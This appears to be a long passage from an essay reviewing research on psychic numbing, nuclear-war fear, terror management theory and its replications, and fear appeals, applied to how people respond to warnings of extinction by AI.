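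The meaning of "psychic numbing" has since moved closer to Anders's idea, and researchers now often use the term for people's insensitivity to large numbers of deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the mechanisms that increased support for nuclear strikes in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. This indifference to other people's deaths differs from a citizen protecting herself from the thought of her own.

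Researchers who tried to measure numbing or denial in ordinary people measured several things at once. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1991 scale whose "denial" items measured overoptimism about humanity's ability to cope with the weapons. Another 1991 study tried to measure psychic numbing by asking people whether they tried to learn about nuclear war, whether they discussed it and whether they blocked their feelings about it. A person who was bored by arms control could have appeared numb on some of those questions.

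### What Americans said about nuclear war

The social psychologist Susan Fiske compared such theories with what people told interviewers. Her *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) drew on more than 50 studies from 1945 onward, and she returned to the subject in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), an article for psychologists. She treated beliefs, feelings and actions separately, which most writers on denial had not done.

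Americans who described nuclear war over the telephone spoke of utter destruction and of nobody being left. About 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. They thought such a war fairly unlikely within ten years, but people in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third on average, and people in Chicago at a half. Fiske observes that Americans were in effect saying they had about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack.

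Yet most of them seldom thought or worried about it, though they reported fear and sadness when an interviewer raised the subject. About 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but hardly anyone wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money. The sociologist Kari Norgaard later described Norwegians who similarly accepted climate change but set it aside. Some people who say they are worried about AI also carry on as before.

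Fiske could not rule out that people were hiding a deeper fear. Clinicians reported intense dread among some patients, but people who choose a therapist known as a peace activist are not typical. Studies of children often found more concern than studies of adults. Beardslee, in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, wrote that some young people were frankly frightened and that many learned of the danger without help from any adult. Fiske also warned that psychologists who were themselves alarmed might assume that everyone else was alarmed too and had suppressed it, a mistake that people alarmed about AI can also make.

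One trend does fit the fear explanation. In 1954, Americans put the chance of another world war at about 50/50, and most thought it would be nuclear. By the early 1980s, they expected a nuclear war to be far deadlier for themselves but thought it somewhat less likely. Perhaps they judged it less likely because it had become more frightening. They may also have reasoned, as many strategists did, that neither side would start a war it would not survive. We can't tell from this trend which explanation is right, because the two surveys asked different questions three decades apart.

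Public concern also rose and fell with events. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer traced how a protest movement faded after 1963. His reasons included that year's treaty banning most nuclear tests, which made the danger seem smaller, and the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent cause. A 1992 review by Robert Schatz and Fiske described another rise and fall in the 1980s, a decade that began with talk of winnable nuclear war and ended with disarmament treaties. People who worry when superpower relations worsen and relax when they improve are responding to evidence, even if they respond too much or too little. Dread may have helped some of them to relax, but events alone could explain why they did.

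### Did the anxious think war less likely?

If dread makes people deny a danger, then frightened people should give lower estimates than calm ones, provided that both started from the same view. The surveys of the 1980s could not meet that condition. They do show how many combinations of worry and expectation exist. Fiske describes work by the psychologist Scott Hamilton and his colleagues, who sorted people by their stance toward nuclear war, and other studies of survivalists, who built shelters and stored food:

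| Group | What they expected | How worried they were |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Human goodness will prevent war | Little |
| Altruistic fatalists | War is quite possible and nobody can prevent it | Little |
| Deterrentists | War is moderately likely | Somewhat |
| Hedonists | War is very likely, so enjoy life now | Moderately |
| Survivalists | War is fairly likely, but they can live through it | Little |

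The romanticists are the most likely to have been engaged in wishful thinking, but they may have been optimistic for other reasons and calm as a result. Fatalists and survivalists were calm without being optimistic, fatalists because they accepted the danger and survivalists because they trusted their shelters.

Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war far more than others did, typically for several minutes a day, and some studies found them more anxious. Two of the studies Fiske reviewed also found that activists thought war more likely than other people did, but her own study did not. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, found that people's emotional response was related to how probable they thought nuclear war was. None of these findings suggests that the most anxious people were the ones denying the danger. However, the results would look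 the same if some frightened people had denied the danger and then felt better, because a survey would now count them as calm. Only a study that follows people as their fear increases can detect this.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. About 100 million Americans watched it. Dozens of research teams questioned people before and after, which made the broadcast an unplanned experiment on the effects of frightening the public.

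People thought about nuclear war more in the weeks after the film, and far fewer said they put the threat out of mind. Several studies found more worry or hopelessness, though results for particular emotions were mixed. Viewers became considerably more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought nuclear war was, and it did not change their views on arms control or defence spending.

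This is the closest the nuclear research comes to a direct test of the fear explanation, which predicts that people's estimates would fall. The estimates neither fell nor rose. Similarly, Engelmann and colleagues found that a much larger loss made people more anxious but not detectably more prone to wishful thinking.

The test was imperfect because people chose whether to watch the film, and those who didn't watch also thought more about nuclear war, probably because newspapers and television covered it so heavily. This makes the film's own effect hard to isolate. The extra worry was modest, and the increase in attention faded after several weeks. People had also had nearly forty years to form a view of how likely nuclear war was, whereas someone hearing about extinction by AI for the first time may have no settled view to limit the effect of fear.

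The response to *The Day After* is also evidence against the idea that people avoid frightening information whenever they can. Publicity had led the public to expect an upsetting film, yet a huge audience watched it. Some viewers then called a free telephone number or contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to find out more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) argued that activists' frightening tactics had numbed many people. That may be true of people who hear such warnings year after year, but this one very frightening film increased attention to the threat for a few weeks.

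An earlier documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also made viewers more anxious without changing their views on policy. When attention to the nuclear threat faded, people may have been pushing the subject away, or they may just have had other things to think about. To show that people were avoiding the subject, researchers would have had to offer them something like the paid survey about a losing share.

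### Nuclear fear since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the nuclear threats that came with it, revived the fear of nuclear war. In a poll that March by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about half of Americans were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons, and another three in ten were somewhat concerned. The American Psychological Association found the same month that 69 percent were worried the invasion would lead to nuclear war. In a 2025 YouGov survey of the United States and five western European countries, between 41 and 55 percent of people thought a third world war was likely within five to ten years, and most expected it to involve nuclear weapons.

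These people do not seem to be denying the danger. But Americans in the 1980s also said they were afraid when asked, and then went weeks without thinking about it. To learn whether that has changed, researchers would have to ask how often people think about the danger, and psychologists have largely stopped asking. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports that research in the field dwindled in the 1990s and that researchers now lack tested questionnaires on nuclear anxiety. Kause and colleagues found 256 articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons between 1987 and January 2024. Only 57 of them used representative samples of the general population, and only 8 used validated scales to measure feelings. Much of the recent work comes from political scientists, who ask whether the public would approve of using the weapons.

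Writers still diagnose avoidance without such data. QOSHE's *Why we avoid thinking about nuclear war* (2026), a psychologist's column, calls denial, avoidance and helplessness the usual response. But its first explanation is that many people don't realize the threat is as serious now as at the height of the Cold War, which is ignorance rather than avoidance.

### Is it reasonable not to think about it?

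Fiske had a friend with cancer who believed she had a one-in-three chance of dying from it and could do nothing to change the odds. She rarely worried, didn't talk about her illness in public and went on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Fiske compared her to the average American facing nuclear war, and defended both. If one citizen's efforts make hardly any difference, worrying about nuclear war only makes people miserable, however large the catastrophe.

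Medical studies show that people are more willing to learn about a threat when they can act on it. Golman and colleagues describe one in which 33 to 47 percent of participants said they would take a test for a condition with no treatment, compared with 80 to 93 percent when a treatment existed. The treatment made the result useful without making the disease less frightening. Antinuclear activists likewise differed from other people mainly in believing that citizens could prevent a war. Their opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's.

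Fiske's defence has a gap, because millions of people who each decide that their attention is worthless can leave a government free to do as it likes. She acknowledged that nobody knows whether citizens' action prevents nuclear war, but even a small chance of helping to prevent everyone's death might be worth an hour of Ruth's time. That gives Ruth a reason to write to her representative but no duty to be frightened, and she could post the letter and think no more about it.

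Avoidance doesn't always bring peace of mind, either. Golman and colleagues cite a study of patients who had part of the bowel removed or bypassed and needed an external pouch. Those who knew the operation was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Patients who might one day have it reversed grew more miserable, because not knowing kept them from adjusting. Ruth can't settle the question of AI by reading, so she may face that sort of uncertainty whether she looks or not. But a half-heard warning could trouble her for longer than one she had thought through.

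Even when inattention is reasonable, it justifies only having no opinion or a loose one. If Ruth says the chance of extinction is one in a million, she is claiming to know something, and the fact that she can't do much about AI isn't evidence for that estimate. By changing the station, she also avoids checking the estimate she started with, and fear may be the reason, even if it had no part in producing the estimate. A frightened friend who settled on 50 percent after one bad night and has avoided the subject since is also leaving her estimate unchecked.

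## Reminders of death and the defence of worldviews

Terror management theory is specifically about the fear of death, whereas wishful thinking and avoidance can follow from any unpleasant prospect, such as an electric shock or a falling share price. The theory proposes that people hold off this fear by defending their worldview and their self-esteem. Some campaigners cite it to explain why the public rejects warnings of extinction by AI. It has inspired many experiments, but researchers who repeated its classic experiment with large samples did not find the effect.

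### From Becker to the laboratory

The American cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that people do most of what they do to avoid facing the fact that they will die. The book won a Pulitzer Prize two months after his death. Becker based his argument on a rereading of psychoanalysis, not on experiments.

In the 1980s the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory. The journal *American Psychologist* rejected an early paper, and an editor told them that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence. They and others have been collecting evidence since. The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* counts more than 1,500 studies.

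*Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021) restates the argument that people could live in permanent terror because they want to stay alive, as other animals do, but know that they will die. In this theory, a cultural worldview, self-esteem and close relationships protect them from that terror. A cultural worldview is a shared picture of reality that explains what life is for and sets standards for living it well. Self-esteem is a person's sense that she meets those standards, and close relationships reassure her that her worldview and self-esteem are sound.

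A worldview also offers a kind of immortality to people who live up to it. Literal immortality is life after death, as in heaven or reincarnation. Symbolic immortality is being part of something that will outlast oneself, such as a family, a nation or other people's memories. Ruth, who teaches geography, may not believe in heaven, but she may like to think that some of her pupils will still know how to read a landscape when she is gone.

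If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them defend that worldview more strongly. Most of the experiments test this prediction, which is called the mortality salience hypothesis.

### Conscious and unconscious thoughts of death

Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon refined terror management theory in *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), proposing that people respond to thoughts of death in one way while they are thinking them and in another way afterwards.

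Suppose Ruth drives past a fatal accident. While she is thinking about it, she uses what the theory calls proximal defences, which deal with the threat itself. She may turn up the radio to distract herself, tell herself that she is a careful driver, or resolve to slow down. Each response removes the thought or makes her own death seem distant, and each has some logic to it.

By the time she gets home, she is no longer thinking about the accident, but death can still come to mind easily. She now uses distal defences, which have no logical connection with dying. She might take unusual pride in her teaching, or judge someone who insults her country more harshly than usual. According to the theory, this makes her feel like a valuable person in a meaningful world, and thoughts of death recede.

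A warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years makes Ruth think consciously about death, so the theory predicts a proximal defence first. *Proximal and Distal Defense* describes how people in that state distort their beliefs to conclude that they have many years left. Ruth might decide that such AI is half a century away. Proximal defence is the part of terror management theory closest to the fear explanation. But she could also push the thought away without forming any view of the risk, or look for something she could do about it. Most of the famous experiments tested distal defences.

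### A standard experiment

Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, followed the usual procedure closely in an online experiment. Participants first answered two questions in writing, one about the thoughts and feelings their own death aroused and one about what they thought would happen when they died and afterwards. A control group answered the same questions about toothache, which is unpleasant but not deadly.

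Ruth would then rate her mood on 20 words such as "interested" and "distressed". This task gives her time to stop thinking consciously about death. Next she would read two short essays, one praising the United States and one criticizing it. She would rate how much she liked each writer, how intelligent and knowledgeable the writer seemed, how much she agreed with the essay and how accurate she thought it was. The experimenters would subtract her score for the critical essay from her score for the patriotic one. According to the theory, the difference should be larger among people who wrote about death than among those who wrote about toothache.

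Nobody asks Ruth how likely anything is. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues found that about 73 percent of the experiments published up to then measured attitudes.

Burke and colleagues found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is unusually large for social psychology. If that figure were right, the average person reminded of death would defend their worldview more strongly than about 79 percent of the control group. But the typical experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group. Results from such small experiments vary widely by chance, and if journals mostly publish the experiments that found an effect, the published average will be much larger than the true effect.

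### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of the effect. It repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and his colleagues, this time with 2,220 participants in 21 American laboratories. As in the standard procedure, participants wrote about death or a control topic, in this case watching television, and then rated a pro-American and an anti-American essay.

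The team also tested whether expert help makes replications more successful. According to a blog post about the project by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), about half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers, including their informal tips, while the rest designed their own version from the published article without expert advice. Reminders of death had no detectable effect in either group. The final paper, published in 2022, reported an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

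One objection was that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when people may have had unusual feelings about essays for and against America. At least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that the team had departed from its published plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When they included only laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

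Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, compared the competing choices. For each one they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here, the two hypotheses were that reminders of death have no effect and that they have the same positive effect everywhere:

| Data used | People | Effect, in standard deviations | Bayes factor |
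|---|---|---|---|
| Main choice of Klein and colleagues | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 to 1 for no effect |
| Chatard and colleagues, everyone | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 for no effect |
| Chatard and colleagues, strictest selection | 225 | 0.18 | 1.3 to 1 for an effect |
| Main choice of Hoogeveen and colleagues | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 to 1 for no effect |

At the laboratories with expert advice, the strictest selection in the table keeps only people who were white, American-born and strongly attached to American culture. The theoretical reason for this is that an essay attacking America threatens only people who value America. But this selection discards about 90 percent of the data and leaves too little to support either side. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 selections, and only two favoured an effect, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

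An early version of the reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), concluded that such small effects made the whole field uninformative. That conclusion was too strong, because *Many Labs 4* repeated only one experiment in one country during one unusual winter. But the laboratories chose that experiment because they expected it to work.

### Later replications

Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran two experiments outside that period. In the first, in 2015, 101 Norwegian students in a laboratory read one pair of essays for and against Norway and another pair about democratic values after a terrorist attack. Writing about death made no difference to their preferences in either pair. The second, in 2019, was the online experiment described above, with 784 Americans. On a nine-point scale, people who had written about death preferred the patriotic essay by 1.15 points, compared with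 1.17 for people who had written about toothache.

A larger project by Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more success with an earlier step in the theory. It tested whether writing about death brings death to mind. Its 22 laboratories in 11 countries recruited 3,447 students, who wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then read an article about a renovated hotel, which served as the delay. To measure how easily death came to mind, the researchers had many of the students complete word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee".

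Students who had written about death produced, on average, 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six. The delay reduced the number of these words. The dual-process model predicts an increase, because it holds that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that these thoughts come to mind more easily once people are distracted.

Rife and colleagues didn't test whether people then defended their worldview, so their result doesn't contradict *Many Labs 4*. They suggest that the usual writing task may bring death to mind too weakly to set off any defence. The data come from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the control group may also have had death on their minds, which could have reduced the difference between the groups.

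### How much of the literature survives

The existing experiments might still contain a real effect that the replications missed. Lihan Chen and colleagues looked for one in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Several methods meant to correct for missing negative results gave conflicting results.

One method uses the pattern across small and large studies to estimate the effect an extremely large study would find. The estimate was between −0.20 and −0.03 standard deviations, which means no effect or a slight one in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Other methods gave a positive effect overall. Two more gave estimates of 25 percent and 19 percent for how often a study with a significant result would succeed again if repeated exactly.

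Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the effects are real, that they vary greatly, and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to about 0.37 standard deviations. That is less than half of the estimate by Burke and colleagues. With 28 people in each group, about average for this research, an experiment would detect an effect of that size only a little more than a quarter of the time.

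Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a critique on a statistics blog, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. After allowing for unpublished failures, its author estimates that 11 percent of all studies ever run would have found a significant effect, with a margin of error that extends down to the 5 percent expected by chance alone. The author therefore argues that every positive result could be a false positive, and sees little sign that some experiments work much better than others. The exceptions are 15 studies with results too strong to be due to chance, which may be real, mistaken or fraudulent.

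The online experiment by Sætrevik and Sjåstad is useful for judging this dispute because it had almost 400 people in each group, about twice as many as Chen and colleagues recommend. It would almost certainly have detected a true effect of 0.37 standard deviations, but it found a difference of 0.01. A defender of the theory could reply that answering questions on a website is a poor way to confront death, and Chen and colleagues do advise replicators to follow expert instructions strictly. But if reminders of death affect people only when experiments are run that carefully, they are unlikely to explain how millions of people react to a headline about AI.

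### Does the theory predict that people will reject warnings about AI?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners on how to win public support for regulating AI. They say reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, which leads them to minimize, avoid or reject information about death. They conclude that most of the public will probably dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

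How a reminder of death affects someone's reaction to a warning about AI should depend on the worldview they are defending. Suppose an engineer believes that technology has always made life better and is proud of her part in that. The warning contradicts her worldview, so a reminder of death should make her more hostile to it. Her brother distrusts technology companies and has said for years that they will ruin us. The warning confirms his worldview, so the same reminder should make him accept it more firmly. Someone whose religion teaches that the world will soon end might also find the warning easier to accept.

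Trippenbach and colleagues notice that people who work on AI safety do not avoid talk of extinction. They suggest that these people are unusual, and that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message. Terror management theory provides a simpler explanation. People who have built a career and a circle of friends around preventing extinction hold the warning as part of their worldview, so they defend that worldview by insisting on the danger.

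The founders' account of the pandemic has the same split. Pyszczynski and colleagues interpret both denial and precaution as proximal defences. Some people called COVID-19 no worse than flu or dismissed it as a political conspiracy, while others wore masks and washed their hands. In surveys, 92 percent of people had followed the health guidelines to at least some extent. American liberals tended to regard the virus as more dangerous than conservatives did, and Pyszczynski and colleagues suggest that reminders of death widened the gap. In their view, fear of death drives people's attitudes whether they think the virus is a major threat or a minor inconvenience.

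They may be right, but if a theory explains both responses to the virus, we can't use it to predict which one Ruth will have when she hears about AI. Fear of death could be her reason for scoffing at the scientist on the radio or for joining a protest against AI companies.

Her response may also depend on what else is on her mind. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people reminded of a particular social norm followed it more if they were also reminded of death, by 0.34 standard deviations. It also found signs of publication bias, and the corrected estimates were smaller. A warning that appeals to the duty to protect children might therefore have a different effect from one that sounds like an attack on science.

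Trippenbach and colleagues also infer something the experiments did not measure. In a standard experiment, people are reminded of death and then rate a separate essay that gives an opinion about their country. A warning about AI is itself the reminder of death, and the question is whether people believe it. Ruth could dislike the scientist for spoiling her evening and still believe him. To test the inference, researchers would have to show people a warning, vary how much it made them think about dying, and then ask them how likely they thought extinction was.

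*The Day After* came fairly close to such a test, and its viewers did not come to think nuclear war less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues regard the film as a success for antinuclear campaigners and explain that viewers in 1983 could relate it to Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why the film held their attention, but not why such a stark reminder of death did not make them deny the danger.

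Trippenbach and colleagues also give two explanations that don't involve fear: people underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. In their message test, extinction mobilized people least of all the themes, but this result cannot distinguish these explanations from fear of death.

### What extinction takes away

Terror management theory implies that the prospect of human extinction differs from that of an ordinary death because it also takes away what people normally use to console themselves about dying. Suppose Ruth learns that she has a fatal illness. She can still hope that her pupils will remember her, that her nieces will have children and that her town will go on. She could not hope for any of these things if she expected AI to kill everyone.

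Robert Jay Lifton, the psychiatrist who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, described these consolations before terror management theory existed. In *The Broken Connection* (1979) he distinguished five ways people achieve a sense of symbolic immortality. They may live on through their descendants, through their work and its influence, through a spiritual victory over death, or through nature, which will outlast them. The fifth is an experience so intense that time and death seem to disappear. A war that killed everybody would leave no descendants and nobody to read people's books, and Lifton thought nuclear weapons had damaged confidence in this continuity even among people who rarely thought about the weapons.

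AI could have the same result, but some people hope that intelligent machines would carry human culture forward after us. For anyone who regards such machines as humanity's descendants, extinction by AI would leave some symbolic immortality intact. Ruth would probably find no comfort in that, because she wants her pupils to grow up.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. The collision would not shorten their lives, yet Scheffler expects that most people would be horrified and that many activities would lose their point. For example, a researcher might see no reason to look for a cancer treatment that will take decades to find.

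People might be horrified only because their children and friends would die in the collision. To remove that reason, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but everyone already alive can live out a natural life. He agrees with James that apathy and despair would spread, and that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do.

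Most of us live quite happily knowing that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century. Scheffler concludes from this case that if we would lose heart on learning that nobody will come after us, then in some respects the existence of strangers who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own survival, or even the survival of the people we love. Ruth's lesson on rivers, for example, makes sense partly because her pupils will live in a future where somebody needs to know about floods.

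Two philosophers who replied in the same book doubted that the loss would be so complete. Harry Frankfurt argued that many things, such as music and friendship, would still be worth caring about for their own sake. Susan Wolf thought people might recover from the first shock and find meaning in looking after one another. She also pointed out that humanity will die out eventually anyway, and few people think this makes their work pointless now. Anyone who thinks near extinction would make work pointless needs to explain why distant extinction doesn't.

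This is the strongest form of the idea that extinction by AI is too demoralizing to accept, because it doesn't require Ruth to be afraid of death. Even someone calm about dying has a reason to want the scientist to be wrong if her work and her hopes depend on there being a next generation. It also explains why extinction might be harder to accept than a danger to her alone.

But people can have a strong motive to disbelieve something and still believe it. The people in James's novel despair because they believe that humanity is infertile. For fear to explain disbelief, people would have to anticipate that despair and turn away before they were convinced. Extinction from AI is also uncertain, unlike the end of humanity in Scheffler's cases. A teacher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent still expects her pupils to grow up. Hinton's estimate is at least as high, and his public warnings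 suggest that he has not despaired.

### Who resists an article about the end of humanity

In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg (one of the theory's founders) and colleagues (2016) tested whether symbolic immortality affects belief in extinction. They gave people an article predicting the end of humanity and measured how much the readers resisted the prediction. They reasoned that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul would have less to lose, because they could expect to live on without the world, while people without that belief could live on only through what they left behind.

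In the first two studies, people who believed in a soul did resist the article less. Levesque (2016) reports in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* that the two groups accepted an unrelated scientific article about equally in the second study, which had 81 participants. This suggests that the believers were not simply more trusting readers.

The third study, with 80 participants, used a questionnaire to make some people think about symbolic immortality. Soul believers who filled it in agreed with the end-of-the-world article less than soul believers who did not. In the fourth study, with 144 participants, the researchers compared the questionnaire with a reminder of the participants' own death and a question about severe dental pain. Soul believers agreed with the article least after the questionnaire, and the reminder of death did not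 produce the same resistance.

In the fifth study, with 74 participants, the researchers moved the end of the world to between 50 and 200 years in the future, so that the participants' friends, families and even future grandchildren would not die in it. This change resembles Scheffler's infertility case. The pattern of results was the same, which suggests that people were not just worried about their relatives.

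These studies support the fear explanation more directly than the essay experiments because they measured whether people agreed with a prediction of extinction. They also show that readers can resist the same article more or less strongly depending on what they hope will outlast them. But the samples were small, and many small studies in this field have proved unreliable. The researchers could not assign people to believe in a soul, and believers may have accepted the article because their religion already taught them that the world will end. The questionnaire is better evidence because the researchers controlled who received it, though they tested its effect only on soul believers.

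If the result is real, people who don't believe in a soul and hope to live on through their work have the strongest motive to reject a warning about AI. This probably describes many AI researchers, including some who issue the warnings.

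## When frightening messages persuade and when they are rejected

People who warn about smoking, HIV or drunk driving have long worried that they will frighten their audience into not listening. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested whether this happens in hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat in frightening terms. They have mostly studied health, but their main theory makes a definite prediction about warnings of extinction by AI.

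In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which high-school students heard talks about dental hygiene. The most frightening talk changed the students' habits least. Janis and others later proposed that moderate fear works best, because some fear motivates people to follow advice but too much makes them stop listening, avoid the subject or disparage the message.

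Later experiments did not support this curve. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) found 21 samples in which researchers compared at least three levels of fear. On average, the most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error.

Howard Leventhal suggested in 1970 that a frightening message sets off two separate processes, one to control the danger and one to control the fear of it. He did not specify when one would dominate the other. Ronald Rogers then developed a theory of what makes warnings succeed, but it explained little about how they fail. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model, which is meant to explain both success and failure.

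### The extended parallel process model

Suppose Ruth picks up a leaflet about skin cancer. She first judges how serious the disease is and how likely she is to get it. She thinks no more about it if it seems trivial or unlikely, but if it seems both serious and likely, she becomes frightened and wants the fear to stop.

She then judges efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is her belief that the recommended action works, for example that sunscreen prevents skin cancer. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can do it, for example that she can remember to put sunscreen on every morning. If she believes both, she controls the danger by buying sunscreen.

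If she doubts either, she controls the fear instead. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version of their 2000 review, describes three ways of doing so. She can deny the danger by telling herself she won't get skin cancer. She can decide that the subject is too frightening to think about. Or she can conclude that the people behind the leaflet are trying to manipulate her and ignore them, a response psychologists call reactance.

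| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | She acts on the danger | She manages her fear by denial, avoidance or anger at the messenger |
| **Low threat** | She ignores the message | She ignores the message |

In this model, as in the fear explanation, people deny a danger only after finding it credible enough to be frightening. The model is less clear about threats that are terrible but improbable. According to Allen and Witte, severity and likelihood add up to the total threat. Taken literally, this means extinction could frighten Ruth even if she thought it almost impossible, because it would be so severe. But they also write that people ignore a threat they consider improbable. The model could therefore imply either fear or indifference in someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a thousand.

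The effects of threat and efficacy on action multiply. If someone believes they can do nothing about a threat, making it more frightening should not make them act. Reviewers of the experiments have disagreed mainly about whether this is true.

### What the reviews found

Allen and Witte combined the results of more than a hundred articles. They found that more frightening messages produced slightly more favourable attitudes, intentions and behaviour (correlations of 0.14, 0.11 and 0.15), but also more denial, avoidance and reactance (0.20). People who reacted more defensively tended to change less. This supports the idea that fear makes people resist a warning, although the 0.20 figure combines denial with avoidance and reactance, which don't require disbelief.

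Comparing the four combinations in the table gave the model less support. Messages with high threat and high efficacy were the most persuasive, as Witte had predicted. But messages with high threat and low efficacy also persuaded people more than messages with low threat did. Threat and efficacy each seemed to help independently, with no sign that one strengthened the effect of the other. Only a few studies allowed this comparison, so Allen and Witte could have missed such an interaction.

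Gjalt-Jorn Peters and his colleagues thought most of the literature could not show when frightening messages persuade. Suppose an experimenter shows smokers a picture of a diseased lung and finds no average effect. The picture may have helped smokers who knew how to quit and put off those who didn't. Writing on Sciencer (2016), Peters argued that an experiment can show whether fear works only if the experiment also raises people's confidence that they can deal with the threat.

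*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, since people often don't follow through on their stated intentions. Six studies qualified. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high (by 0.71). Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) concluded that frightening people works only in rare circumstances, and that people with low efficacy react defensively.

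Tannenbaum and colleagues took the opposite approach and included as many experiments as they could. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the more frightening message responded more favourably than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The largest recent review, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), left out attitudes and found an average of 0.31. The two reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Both checked for missing negative results and found little sign of them, in contrast to the research on terror management.

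| Review | Evidence | What it measured | Effect with efficacy information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

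Researchers agree that a warning works better when people believe they can do something about the threat. They disagree about whether fear has any effect on people who don't believe this. Six studies are weak evidence that it has none, but the larger reviews have a weakness too. They mostly compare experiments that mentioned a remedy with experiments that didn't, and these also differ in topic, audience and much else. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 15 papers that varied both fear and efficacy within the same experiment.

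### Do frightening messages backfire?

A warning backfires if it leaves people less persuaded than they would have been without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfiring under many conditions, including messages with and without efficacy statements, messages about one-time and repeated behaviour, and audiences in different cultures. They found none in which fear appeals backfired on average.

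Frightening messages can persuade on average even when they fail with some people. In an HIV experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter, some people read that condoms prevent infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. The frightening message raised intentions by 0.76 standard deviations in the first group and lowered them by 0.19 in the second. Each comparison had 30 people, so the small drop could easily be due to chance. Wong and Cappella ran a similar comparison with over 270 people on each side. The frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and almost exactly zero when it was low. This fits the view of Peters and his colleagues, but the message did not backfire at low efficacy.

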